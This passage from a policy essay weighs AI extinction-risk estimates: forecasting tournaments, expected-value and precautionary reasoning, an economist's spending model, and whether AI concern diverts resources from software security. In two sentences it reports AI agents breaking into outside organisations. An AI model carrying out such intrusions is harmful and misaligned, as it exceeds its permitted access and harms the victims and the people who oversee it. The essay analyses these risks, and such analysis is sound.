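They make a strong case that nobody can check these probabilities, but they are less careful about whether the estimates are too high or too low. They mention only in a footnote why forecasters might underestimate the risk, and they set those reasons aside on the grounds that the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions. But they also assert that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is an unproven claim about the same probability. One reader of the essay replied that the uncertainty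 applies in both directions.

### The forecasting tournament

The most elaborate attempt to get better estimates was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with strong records on questions about politics and economics. They made forecasts alone and in teams, wrote down their reasons, and tried to persuade each other. The organisers offered prizes for good explanations.

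Nobody could wait until 2100 to score the long-range forecasts, so the organisers used "reciprocal scoring". Participants earned more if they correctly predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. Rose Hadshar, in an account written with the Institute, gives these median forecasts:

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
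| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people survive | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts' estimate of the chance of extinction was about eight times the superforecasters' for 2100 and 200 times theirs for 2030. Only about 30 AI experts answered these questions.

In the worked example, the better programme depends on which period of the superforecasters' extinction forecasts is used. Their forecast for 2030 averages about 1.25 in 10 million a year over eight years, a hundredth of the break-even probability. Their forecast for 2100 averages about 5 in 100,000 a year, or four times break-even. The AI programme would therefore be a good use of money if its effects lasted all century, but not if it reduced only this decade's risk.

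Reciprocal scoring rewards people for agreeing with the group, whether or not the group is right. Hadshar reports that those who predicted others' answers best also gave lower estimates of extinction risk. This is reassuring only if skill at predicting other people carries over to predicting AI. It may not, because superforecasters gained their advantage mainly by predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing such questions together.

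The tournament's participants argued for months, but hardly anyone changed their mind. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed their views, since nobody would soon prove them wrong about the distant future. A few months before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had themselves warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments fit this subject poorly, because feedback is slow and good proxies are hard to find.

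The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were very concerned about it, and described the exercise in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. Narayanan and Kapoor note that much of the disagreement came from general views about how the world works.

Estimates of extinction risk can depend more on how the question is asked than on who answers it. Members of the public gave estimates about a million times lower when they saw examples of rare events and answered in odds than when they answered in percentages. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* explains that people usually treat a tiny probability as zero, but exaggerate it when asked to think about it. A survey about extinction may therefore create some of the concern it measures.

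By 2025 the organisers could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI's progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance, and experts 8.6 per cent, that AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems did so in July of that year. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent.

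These results weaken the superforecasters' case where it depended on slow progress. They don't show that the experts are right about extinction, because someone can predict test scores well and still be wrong about what very capable systems would do. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy was barely correlated with beliefs about long-term risk.

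The Institute's more recent survey, in May and June 2026, separated these issues by asking about two possible futures. In the slow-progress future, AI is still a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid-progress future, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work by then. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's probability that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10 per cent of people within a five-year period. With slow progress, the estimates were 0.08 per cent by 2030, 1 per cent by 2050 and 2 per cent by 2100. With rapid progress, they were 1, 5 and 10 per cent.

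Experts and superforecasters agreed much more about smaller disasters. In the survey, the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70 per cent, and members of the public gave 35 per cent. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure. Superforecasters expect AI to do serious damage, but in the 2022 tournament they gave only a 0.73 per cent chance that it would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050.

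Both groups at the tournament also wanted AI to receive the largest share of an extra $10,000 for preventing catastrophes. The superforecasters wanted this even though they thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. When asked after the tournament to divide $50 billion as if nobody were yet spending anything on prevention, they gave nuclear weapons the most. They seem to have thought nuclear war was the larger risk but that AI had received too little money.

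### Declining to give a number

The usual reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that a government cannot avoid giving the risk some weight. If it funds the software programme in the worked example and accepts the assumptions about how well each programme works, it is acting as if the annual probability of catastrophe were below 1.25 in 100,000, even if it has never written that number down. Price similarly says that doing nothing is one of the options, so people have to choose with whatever rough evidence they have.

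The reply is correct about budgets, but the government's choice doesn't reveal a belief about extinction unless we know all its other reasons. The government may reject the AI programme because it doubts that the programme works, or because it thinks voters deserve a better explanation.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments take measures that would be worthwhile even if the risk of catastrophe were negligible. Governments can justify these measures without estimating that risk, which is an advantage. The difficult cases are measures that would be worthwhile only if the risk were substantial, such as a costly delay to a new model. A government that always rejects such measures because the probabilities are unreliable gives the risk no weight in the decisions that depend on it.

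Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asks what "the probability of doom" assumes people will do to prevent it. Astronomers can calculate the risk from an asteroid as if nobody tried to deflect it. But it is hard to say what would happen with AI "without safety work", because developers work on making their systems controllable partly to satisfy customers who want products that follow instructions.

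### Choosing when nobody trusts the probabilities

One response is to calculate an expected value anyway, by averaging the possible estimates according to how likely each is to be right. Suppose an official is 90 per cent confident that the annual risk is one in a billion, but sees a 10 per cent chance that it is one in 1,000. The average is about one in 10,000, which is eight times the break-even probability. Almost all of it comes from the higher estimate, which the official thinks is probably wrong. Uncertainty therefore often strengthens the case for spending. This is logical, but it makes the answer depend heavily on how much credence the most worried experts deserve.

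The precautionary principle avoids some of this arithmetic. In its weak form, which few people object to, scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying cheap measures against serious harm. In its strong form, anyone who wants to do something potentially dangerous must first show that it is safe. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics* (2025) counts the European Union's AI Act as an official use of the principle. AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) argues that risk frameworks built on the principle are poorly suited to generative AI.

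The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long objected that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every option, because the alternatives have dangers too. If a government allows an AI system that reads medical scans, patients may die of its mistakes, but if it bans the system, patients may die of tumours that the system would have found. The principle forbids both choices unless people ignore one of these dangers. Sunstein thinks they usually do, because they notice the risks of a new technology more readily than the risks of going without it.

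He also accepts that probabilities are sometimes missing altogether, a condition called Knightian uncertainty after the economist Frank Knight. *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context* lists AI among the problems where this may apply, and describes the temptation to respond with maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, recommends maximin for AI on the grounds that AI creates a meaningful risk of catastrophe that regulators cannot yet quantify.

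Maximin is sensible only under certain conditions, and the philosopher John Rawls, who used it in his theory of justice, named three. The chooser must have little basis for estimating probabilities, care little about gains beyond a secure minimum, and face alternatives whose worst outcomes are intolerable. AI may meet the first and third conditions, but the second is doubtful because the gains people would give up could include treatments for fatal diseases. Restrictions could also have a catastrophic worst case, for instance if they left the most dangerous systems to less careful developers.

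Maximin also gives little help with the worked example. The AI programme makes extinction slightly less likely but not impossible, so everyone dies in the worst case whichever programme the government chooses. Maximin can favour a measure only if the measure removes the worst outcome, as a completely effective ban might, or makes that outcome less bad.

Governments can instead look for robust measures, which do reasonably well across many possible futures. Suppose a third programme, at the same cost, secures the computers that run hospitals and power stations. It prevents 60 software deaths a year and cuts the probability of an AI catastrophe by 0.05 per cent of its value. If the annual risk of catastrophe is zero, it saves 60 lives, compared with 100 for the software programme and none for the AI programme. If the risk is one in 1,000, it saves an expected 4,060 lives, compared with 100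 for the software programme and 8,000 for the AI programme. The third programme is the best of the three only in a narrow range of probabilities, but it always saves more than half as many lives as the best one.

This is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, and it is probably the best default when reasonable people disagree by a factor of 100. But if the risk really is high, the robust third programme gives up nearly half of the benefit, and generally useful measures may not be enough, even in combination. One of the essay's readers pointed out that a policy should also help if the risk turns out to be large.

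A government can also pay for better information before it commits itself. Suppose it thinks that the annual risk is equally likely to be one in a million or one in 10,000. The AI programme would save 8 expected lives in the first case and 800 in the second, an average of 404, so it beats the software programme's 100. If a perfect study could reveal which case was true, the government would choose software in the first and AI in the second:

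(100 + 800) ÷ 2 = 450

The study would add 46 expected lives a year, so it would be worth about a tenth of the budget. A real study would be worth less because it would leave some doubt, and it would be worth nothing if no result could change the decision. The tournament suggests that more debate among forecasters would not achieve much. Tests of what agents do when nobody stops them, and of which safeguards work, seem more promising. Waiting for the results is reasonable only if the dangerous choices can be postponed until then.

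### How low should the bar be?

Expected value can lead to absurd conclusions when harms are large enough. A stranger asks you for $10 and says that otherwise he will kill a trillion people by magic. If there were one chance in a billion that he was telling the truth, the expected loss from refusing would be 1,000 deaths. However much you doubted him, he could threaten more people, so paying would always seem justified. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of eternal reward makes it rational to believe in God.

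Narayanan and Kapoor worry that some concern about AI has this form, especially when people count everyone who might live in the future. If extinction also prevented 8 trillion future lives, the break-even probability in the worked example would fall to about 1 in 80 million a year. Whether to count those lives is a disputed ethical question, which forecasting can't resolve.

Ignoring every probability below some cutoff would stop the mugger, but it could also hide small risks that add up. If 1,000 laboratories each ran a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe, every one of them might fall below the cutoff, though the combined risk would be about one in 1,000. A better response is to ask what evidence supports the probability. The mugger has given no evidence of magical powers, and paying could as easily cause deaths as prevent them. With AI, researchers can at least study real systems and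 identify how those systems might do harm.

If we count only people now alive, the break-even probability of 1.25 in 100,000 is not especially small. An American's yearly risk of dying on the road is about ten times higher, and governments regularly spend money to reduce risks of that size. The worry about Pascal's mugging therefore applies mainly to estimates far below those of the superforecasters, or to calculations that include enormous future populations.

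Price argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it, a principle he calls "big bang, low bar". He mainly criticises a 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which told readers to stop talking about an AI doomsday and attend to present risks. Price replies that some leading AI scientists take the danger seriously, so anyone who dismisses it needs to be extremely sure. He compares this with criminal trials, in which the prosecution has to prove more than the defence because a wrongful conviction is so serious.

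He uses commercial aviation as a benchmark, with about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one in 10 million flights. He suggests this rate as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk for AI that could threaten humanity. The limit is hard to apply because he doesn't say whether it covers a year, a century or the launch of one system. He also takes it from accidents that kill at most a few hundred people. If the limit falls in proportion to the number of possible deaths, as his principle seems to require, then for 8 billion people it would be tens of millions of times lower, a level no technology could meet or be shown to meet.

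Price's argument works much better as a case for studying the risk. Suppose someone gives only one chance in 1,000 that the superforecasters' estimate of extinction by 2100 is about right, and otherwise puts the risk at zero. Their overall estimate would be about one in 260,000, which is still well above one in 10 million. Even someone who distrusts the forecasts this much could support funding a few research teams, because the teams cost very little and the whole world would be at stake.

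This doesn't show that governments should restrict AI at such low probabilities. A study costs its funders money, whereas a ban can seriously harm patients, users and companies, and a bad one may increase the danger. Price's comparison with criminal trials can also support the case against restrictions, since those who want to restrict people's freedom usually have to justify doing so. He mostly avoids this problem because he asks only that researchers consider short-term and long-term risks together and that respected institutions stop dismissing either.

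### What an economist would spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Jones (2025) applies the methods American agencies use to decide how much to spend on safety. These agencies value an average American's life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of American economic output per head. Jones also points out that during the Covid-19 pandemic the United States gave up about 4 per cent of its output in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent, though he doesn't claim that this was the right amount.

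Jones's model assumes that AI will arrive and bring a single risk of extinction after ten years. In his baseline, that risk is 1 per cent. Spending can eliminate at most half of it, and spending an entire year's output would eliminate a quarter. People in the model care only about themselves, not future generations, and each extra dollar of consumption is worth less to them the more they already consume.

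With these numbers, the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of national output every year for ten years. For the United States that would be more than $4 trillion a year. The table shows how changing each assumption on its own affects the result.

| Assumption | Best annual spending (share of output) |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Extinction risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Extinction risk is 2% | 23.2% |
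| Spending can eliminate only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's output removes only a fifth of the eliminable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The risk comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| Future people count as much as one extra generation | 29.5% |

Every result in the table is huge, but spending can also fall to nothing. People in the model should spend nothing if the following product is less than one:

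Share of eliminable risk that a year's output removes × number of years × value of the lives at risk

Jones measures the last term in years of output. A typical 40-year-old will have less life left in ten years, so the value today of what remains is about 120 years of consumption rather than 180. Half of a 1 per cent risk, multiplied by 120, is 0.6. The product is therefore 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, well above one. If the extinction risk were 0.1 per cent, the product would be 0.3, and the best amount to spend would be zero.

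Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions. On average, the right amount to spend was 8.1 per cent of output. It was at least 1 per cent in about 65 per cent of runs and nothing in a third of them. He drew the extinction risk evenly from between 0 and 2 per cent, so the average risk was still 1 per cent. The results depend on his assumptions, so they can't be used to judge whether 1 per cent is a good estimate. Gilson (2026) quotes Jones as saying that he can't give the exact right number.

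The model's result depends heavily on whose forecasts are used. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction by 2050 at 1.1 per cent, close to Jones's baseline, while the superforecasters put it at 0.03 per cent. Even if all of that 0.03 per cent risk fell within the next ten years, the product would be only 0.09, and under the model people should spend nothing.

There is less evidence still for Jones's assumption about how well spending works. Nobody has tried to spend a year's economic output on AI safety, and there may not be enough useful projects or qualified people. The assumption may also be too pessimistic about cheap measures. In the baseline, removing the first 1 per cent of the eliminable risk costs about 1.5 per cent of a year's output, or more than $400 billion in the United States. A measure that achieved this for $1 billion would be worth considering even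 at the superforecasters' low estimate. For about 340 million Americans, its value would be:

340 million × $10 million × 0.0003 × 0.5 × 0.01 ≈ $5 billion

The superforecasters' estimate therefore doesn't rule out spending a billion dollars on a project, though someone would have to show that the project would remove 1 per cent of the risk that can be eliminated.

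## Does attention to AI risk take attention and money from other risks?

If a government took a billion dollars from hospital inspections to spend on AI safety, patients would be harmed, and any estimate of the lives saved would have to subtract the lives lost. Many critics call concern about AI a distraction and think it already does this kind of harm. Most of them mean specifically the fear that AI could wipe out humanity.

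### The distraction argument

The best-known version of this argument is Nature's June 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, published shortly after the statement that ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The editorial argued that if people imagine AI as an all-powerful machine, countries will race to build it, which brings investment to technology companies and weakens the case for regulating them. It also argued that doomsday talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

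Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, had made a similar appeal in May, after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton spoke publicly about AI's dangers. They pointed out that many experts had been warning about its present harms for years. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) asked whether extinction from AI was as pressing as the ongoing pandemic, the imminent threat of nuclear war created by Russia's war in Ukraine, and catastrophic climate change, which had very likely begun.

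The Brookings commentary *Are AI existential risks real* (July 2025) is more moderate. It accepts that a badly controlled superintelligence would be dangerous and that developers will eventually have to deal with the problem. But it argues that policymakers and researchers have limited resources and should spend most of them on more urgent AI harms. It therefore approves of governments paying less attention to existential risk at that year's summit in Paris than at earlier ones.

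Brookings based this ranking on the view that progress in AI had slowed and that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents could soon do research even as well as a human technician. Later that month AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and a year later OpenAI's agents spent days breaking into another company. Resources are still limited, but it is now much harder to argue that the danger is so remote that dealing with it can wait. Even if Brookings were right about priorities, that would not show that fear of extinction had taken attention or money from other risks.

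Brauner and Chan (2023) replied to the critics in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that people can talk about present harms too. Price accepts that time and money are finite but thinks this is a reason for the same community to study short-term and long-term risks together, since separate specialists may work inefficiently. Whether these replies succeed depends on which resources are scarce.

### What could run short

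Concern about AI could take public worry, news space, legislative time, or expert staff and money away from other risks. Worry is the least limited of these, since someone who reads about a dangerous chatbot may start to worry about the software in her car too. News space is more limited, because a front page or evening bulletin has room for only a few stories, though a website has room for many more.

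Legislatures sit for a limited number of days, and a committee can examine only a few bills closely. But a legislator can introduce a bill with very little effort, so the 211 state AI bills that Arkoudas counted in January 2024 don't measure how much time legislators spent on AI.

Expert staff are probably the scarcest resource. An engineer who spends the week testing an AI model for security flaws cannot spend it checking an infusion pump, and training another engineer takes years. Money is easier to find because a donor or a treasury can increase the total, but an agency with a fixed annual budget has to take the money for a new AI team from its other work.

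### Three experiments on public worry

The best evidence on public worry comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, none of whom took part more than once. The February experiment had 3,000 American participants, the May experiment had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the June experiment had 4,800 Americans.

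Each participant in the main groups read five headlines with short opening texts. One group read about existential risks from AI, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and another about benefits. The control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news stories in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ only in topic.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table gives the effects of reading about existential risk. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, chance alone will produce some apparent effects. The adjusted P values allow for this, and researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as significant.

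| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
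| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing existential harm. Six of the seven ratings for immediate harm also rose, though mostly by amounts that could be due to chance. If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, those ratings would have fallen.

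The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the perceived impact of immediate harm in the second experiment, which narrowly missed significance. The third experiment asked the same question and found a small rise. A simple average of the two is a fall of about 0.16 points on a ten-point scale:

(−0.42 + 0.11) ÷ 2 ≈ −0.16

Headlines about extinction may make present harms look slightly smaller by comparison, but the experiments don't consistently show this. In the third experiment, participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to cause it.

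Participants can also rate every danger ten out of ten, but a minister with 20 inspectors has to choose where to send them. The participants read five headlines and answered soon afterwards, but governments hear from lobbyists and advisers for years. An experiment of this kind can't show what a parliament would have debated, or whom an agency would have hired, if nobody had talked about extinction.

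Hoes says in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones, which is a fair summary of the experiments. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* grants that some worries distract from others, but it goes too far when it treats the experiments as proof that the distraction claim is simply untrue.

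### Which warnings move people?

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) made people choose between concerns. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each respondent answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time, and so saw each message about three times on average.

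Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had a modest effect. Those about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

Trippenbach and colleagues are campaigners who believe the existential danger is real and want the public to demand rules. They had no obvious reason to make warnings of extinction look weak, but the result supports their recommended strategy of talking about jobs and children. Some theme also has to come last under their method, so it can't show that one worry reduces another.

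In their June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. If AI as a whole ranks that low, fear of extinction from AI has probably not drawn much public attention away from other risks.

This is less reassuring about governments. Trippenbach and colleagues note that elites and institutions largely determine policy when the public cares little about an issue. Nature's editors were worried about a small group with unusual access to power, and opinion surveys can't measure that group's influence.

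### Does talk of extinction set the agenda?

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) breaks the distraction argument into premises. Critics think talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates while arguing for self-regulation, lets companies steer discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to write laws for future AI. Their argument also needs the premise that these effects distract people from the harm AI does now.

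Swoboda and colleagues accept that funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear of AI. Executives were powerful before anyone asked them about extinction, and industries such as tobacco and energy have usually played down the dangers of their products. Companies also respond to present harms that embarrass them, as Google did when it took an image generator offline for producing historically inaccurate pictures.

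On legislation, they cite California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who in 2024 signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. That example is out of date, because he signed a law on frontier models the following year. He also signed one on companion chatbots that autumn, so the state legislated on both kinds of risk.

The objection about causes is a good one, but attention could shift without any of the four effects. A ministry with three AI specialists might have them spend a year testing models for dangerous abilities, leaving nobody to examine its benefits software. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some distraction is possible. For example, removing biased material from training data might be a priority for someone worried about present harms but useless to someone worried about extinction. Uuk, one of Swoboda's co-authors, works for the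 Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development.

Much of their evidence that present harms have continued to get attention comes from indicators that Grunewald collected in 2023. After the extinction warnings that spring, Google searches for many AI ethics organisations and for harms such as algorithmic bias held steady or rose, and campaigners on those harms kept gaining Twitter followers. In August the Ford Foundation gave one of the campaigners' organisations, the Algorithmic Justice League, $1.33 million over three years, compared with a 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. In October President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses.

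Some evidence did suggest that existential risk was drawing attention away from other risks. At the British government's AI safety summit in November, three of the four roundtables on risks covered subjects related to existential risk. In a statistical model of the search data, interest in existential risk was associated with a moderate fall in searches about copyright but had no clear effect on most other topics.

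None of this is strong evidence. The release of a new model can increase searches for all AI topics, which would hide any competition between them. Foundations can take months to approve a grant, so money awarded in August may reflect a decision made before the spring. The indicators make a sudden collapse in support for work on present harms unlikely, but they can't rule out a slower loss.

### The case that diversion is real

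*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) reports that researchers who work on present harms complain that people worried about extinction are better organised, recruit more university students and have placed sympathisers in influential positions. According to the paper, others dispute both the imbalance and the idea that one side's gain has to be the other's loss.

*Humanity in the Age of AI* lists three consequences of the focus on speculative risks: funding goes to the wrong problems, dominant companies present themselves as the only credible safety experts and so escape competition and privacy law, and the public comes to accept present harms as necessary to avoid an apocalypse. These are plausible, but the paper doesn't measure them. Its example of misallocated funding is the rising cost of AI research and development, but most of that money pays for building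 AI, which many people who fear extinction want to slow down.

The British government provided better evidence in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. An organisation with limited staff had chosen some AI risks over others. But fear of extinction may not have been the main reason, because the announcement emphasised crime and national security.

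### What about ordinary software?

Nearly all of this evidence compares one worry about AI with another. It could show whether fear of extinction distracts people from biased algorithms, but not whether concern about AI reduces the effort put into checking conventional software. Hoes and Gilardi asked about the importance of other societal issues, but their article reports results only on AI's capabilities and the likelihood and impact of its effects.

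Most of the disasters on Arkoudas's list happened when very few officials worried about AI. The magazine Computer Weekly reported on subpostmasters' problems with Horizon in 2009, and the authorities took more than a decade to overturn even the first large group of convictions. Concern about AI can't have caused neglect that began before it, though it could have made the neglect last longer.

Horizon then received enormous attention just when AI might have crowded it out. In January 2024, two months after the British summit on AI safety, a television drama about the subpostmasters made the scandal front-page news. Parliament passed a law that May to quash hundreds of convictions. The CrowdStrike outage led the news around the world two months later. These cases show that software failures can still get news coverage and legislative time. But they are exceptionally dramatic, and a faulty hospital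 pump may get less of both.

The European Union's lawmaking also suggests that attention to AI has not crowded out other software risks. The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024, then in October adopted a cybersecurity law for products with digital elements and a new product liability law that covers software. The European Commission had proposed both software laws in September 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and they passed even though concern about AI grew fastest in the years between. In contrast, the Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw a separate proposal on liability for AI. The software laws might still have been stricter or passed sooner if officials had not been busy with AI.

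The budgets were very unequal too, at least in the United States. For 2024 Congress provided up to $10 million for the new AI Safety Institute, while the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had nearly $3 billion. CISA defends federal networks and warns companies and utilities about weaknesses in their software. Taking the institute's full $10 million from CISA would have cut CISA's budget by about a third of 1 per cent.

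### An agency that shrank for other reasons

CISA's workforce did shrink soon afterwards, from about 3,300 in January 2025 to 2,389 that December, a fall of 28 per cent, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Ask GAO to Examine CISA Staffing Cuts*. The Trump administration then proposed further cuts for 2027, though sources disagree on the amount of money involved. Clark and Mannix (2026), in *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections*, report a reduction of $700 million and perhaps 900 more layoffs. MeriTalk's *Trump's CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts, AI Threats* gives $385 million and about 867 posts.

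The White House gave reasons other than attention to AI for the cuts at CISA, a software-security agency that lost more than a quarter of its staff while AI was attracting attention. ITPro's *US lawmakers say CISA cuts raise 'serious concerns'* quotes the White House's claim that CISA had been part of a "Censorship Industrial Complex", a reference to the agency's work on misinformation. The administration also said it wanted to remove duplicated programmes and return CISA to its core work.

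AI safety did not obviously gain from these cuts. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, and in June his administration removed "safety" from the AI institute's name. Reported dismissals at the FDA and the road safety agency in February 2025 included staff who worked on AI medical devices and automated cars. The same cost-cutting affected work on both AI and conventional products.

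IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left* mentions reports that the government reassigned some CISA staff to immigration enforcement. Direct evidence that AI takes resources from other risks would similarly identify named posts or sums of money that moved from software security to AI safety.

Without such records, researchers need a comparison, because matching sums don't prove that money was transferred. Suppose a country creates an AI institute with a budget of $30 million in the same year that its software-security agency's budget falls from $500 million to $470 million. If a similar neighboring country creates no AI institute, and its agency's budget falls from $500 million to $465 million because of a recession, the first country's cut may also have had a cause other than the institute.

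Change with an AI institute: 470 − 500 = −30

Change without one: 465 − 500 = −35

The agency in the country with the institute did slightly better. Unless the countries differ in some other important way, the recession, not the AI institute, explains the cut. It is just as easy to miss a real loss to AI when a budget grows. An agency whose budget rises from $500 million to $510 million has still lost $30 million to AI if it would have received $540 million without the AI spending.

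### Worry about AI can also pay for ordinary security

Some of the pressure to rebuild CISA now comes from concern about AI. At a Senate hearing in November 2026, Senator Elissa Slotkin asked Michael LoSapio, the nominee to lead the agency, whether it had enough resources now that AI helps attackers find weaknesses and work faster. LoSapio declined to promise a larger budget. He said more money doesn't necessarily mean more security, and that he would first look for gaps.

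The White House has since announced a hiring drive. IBTimes UK reports that CISA has added more than 200 people to critical roles and expects to add more than 400 others in the coming months. Federal agencies must also fix certain especially dangerous flaws within three days. It isn't clear how much of this is due to AI, since officials were already discussing the need to rebuild in June and lawmakers had complained about the cuts for months. But politicians are citing AI to argue for more spending on conventional software security.

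A similar case occurred within Anthropic. In its August 2026 post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company described moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work after it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations. If those engineers would otherwise have built new features, concern about AI moved staff from product development to work that any software company needs.

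The example is limited because the figure is Anthropic's own and counts people moved, not flaws fixed. Reliability also helps to sell products, so the company might have moved some of these people anyway. Most of the benefit may go to Anthropic and its customers. If the company later hires security engineers to fill gaps, it could draw them away from hospitals or public agencies that pay less, and the same concern about AI that strengthened security at Anthropic would then weaken it there.

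Security is also where the two concerns overlap most. Locking down a server stops human thieves as well as AI agents, and when maintainers fix a flaw because they fear AI attackers, human attackers can't use it either. The overlap is much smaller for software that fails without an attacker. Better passwords would not have corrected Horizon's false shortfalls or given MCAS a second sensor reading. If AI is crowding out work on conventional software, the field is therefore more likely to be losing engineers and inspectors who check that a program does the right thing. Regulators could check for this by publishing how many inspections they complete each year, how many of these posts are vacant, and where departing staff go.

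## Should the law single out AI, or cover all software by its use?

When a government has few inspectors, the wording of its laws largely determines which programs they look at. Horizontal regulation sets rules for a technology across all its uses, while vertical regulation sets rules for one sector or use, whatever the technology. The best direct test of what an AI-only law would miss comes from New South Wales, Australia. In *Are We Regulating the Right Digital Systems?*, Bello y Villarino, Weatherall and colleagues (2025) studied 163 automated decision-making systems that state agencies were using or building in early 2024. These systems make decisions about members of the public or help officials make them, and only some use AI.

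### A test on 163 government systems

The researchers used the definition of AI in the EU's AI Act. It covers systems that work with some autonomy and infer from their input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. The European Commission's guidelines exclude programs that only carry out rules written by people. Bello y Villarino and colleagues think the guidelines also exclude older statistical techniques such as regression, even though these learn from data too.

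To assess risk, the researchers used the state's own AI Assessment Framework, which agencies must follow when they buy or build AI. It treats a system as a potentially elevated risk if it meets any of six conditions, such as directly influencing a government decision with legal effects, using sensitive personal information, or producing results that nobody can explain. Agencies don't have to use the framework for other software, but the researchers could apply its conditions to any program.

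One researcher rated all 163 systems from short written descriptions, in separate passes over several weeks so that earlier ratings would not influence later ones. The descriptions were clear enough to answer both questions for 113 systems.

| | Not AI | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Potentially elevated risk | 29 | 20 |
| No elevated risk | 34 | 30 |

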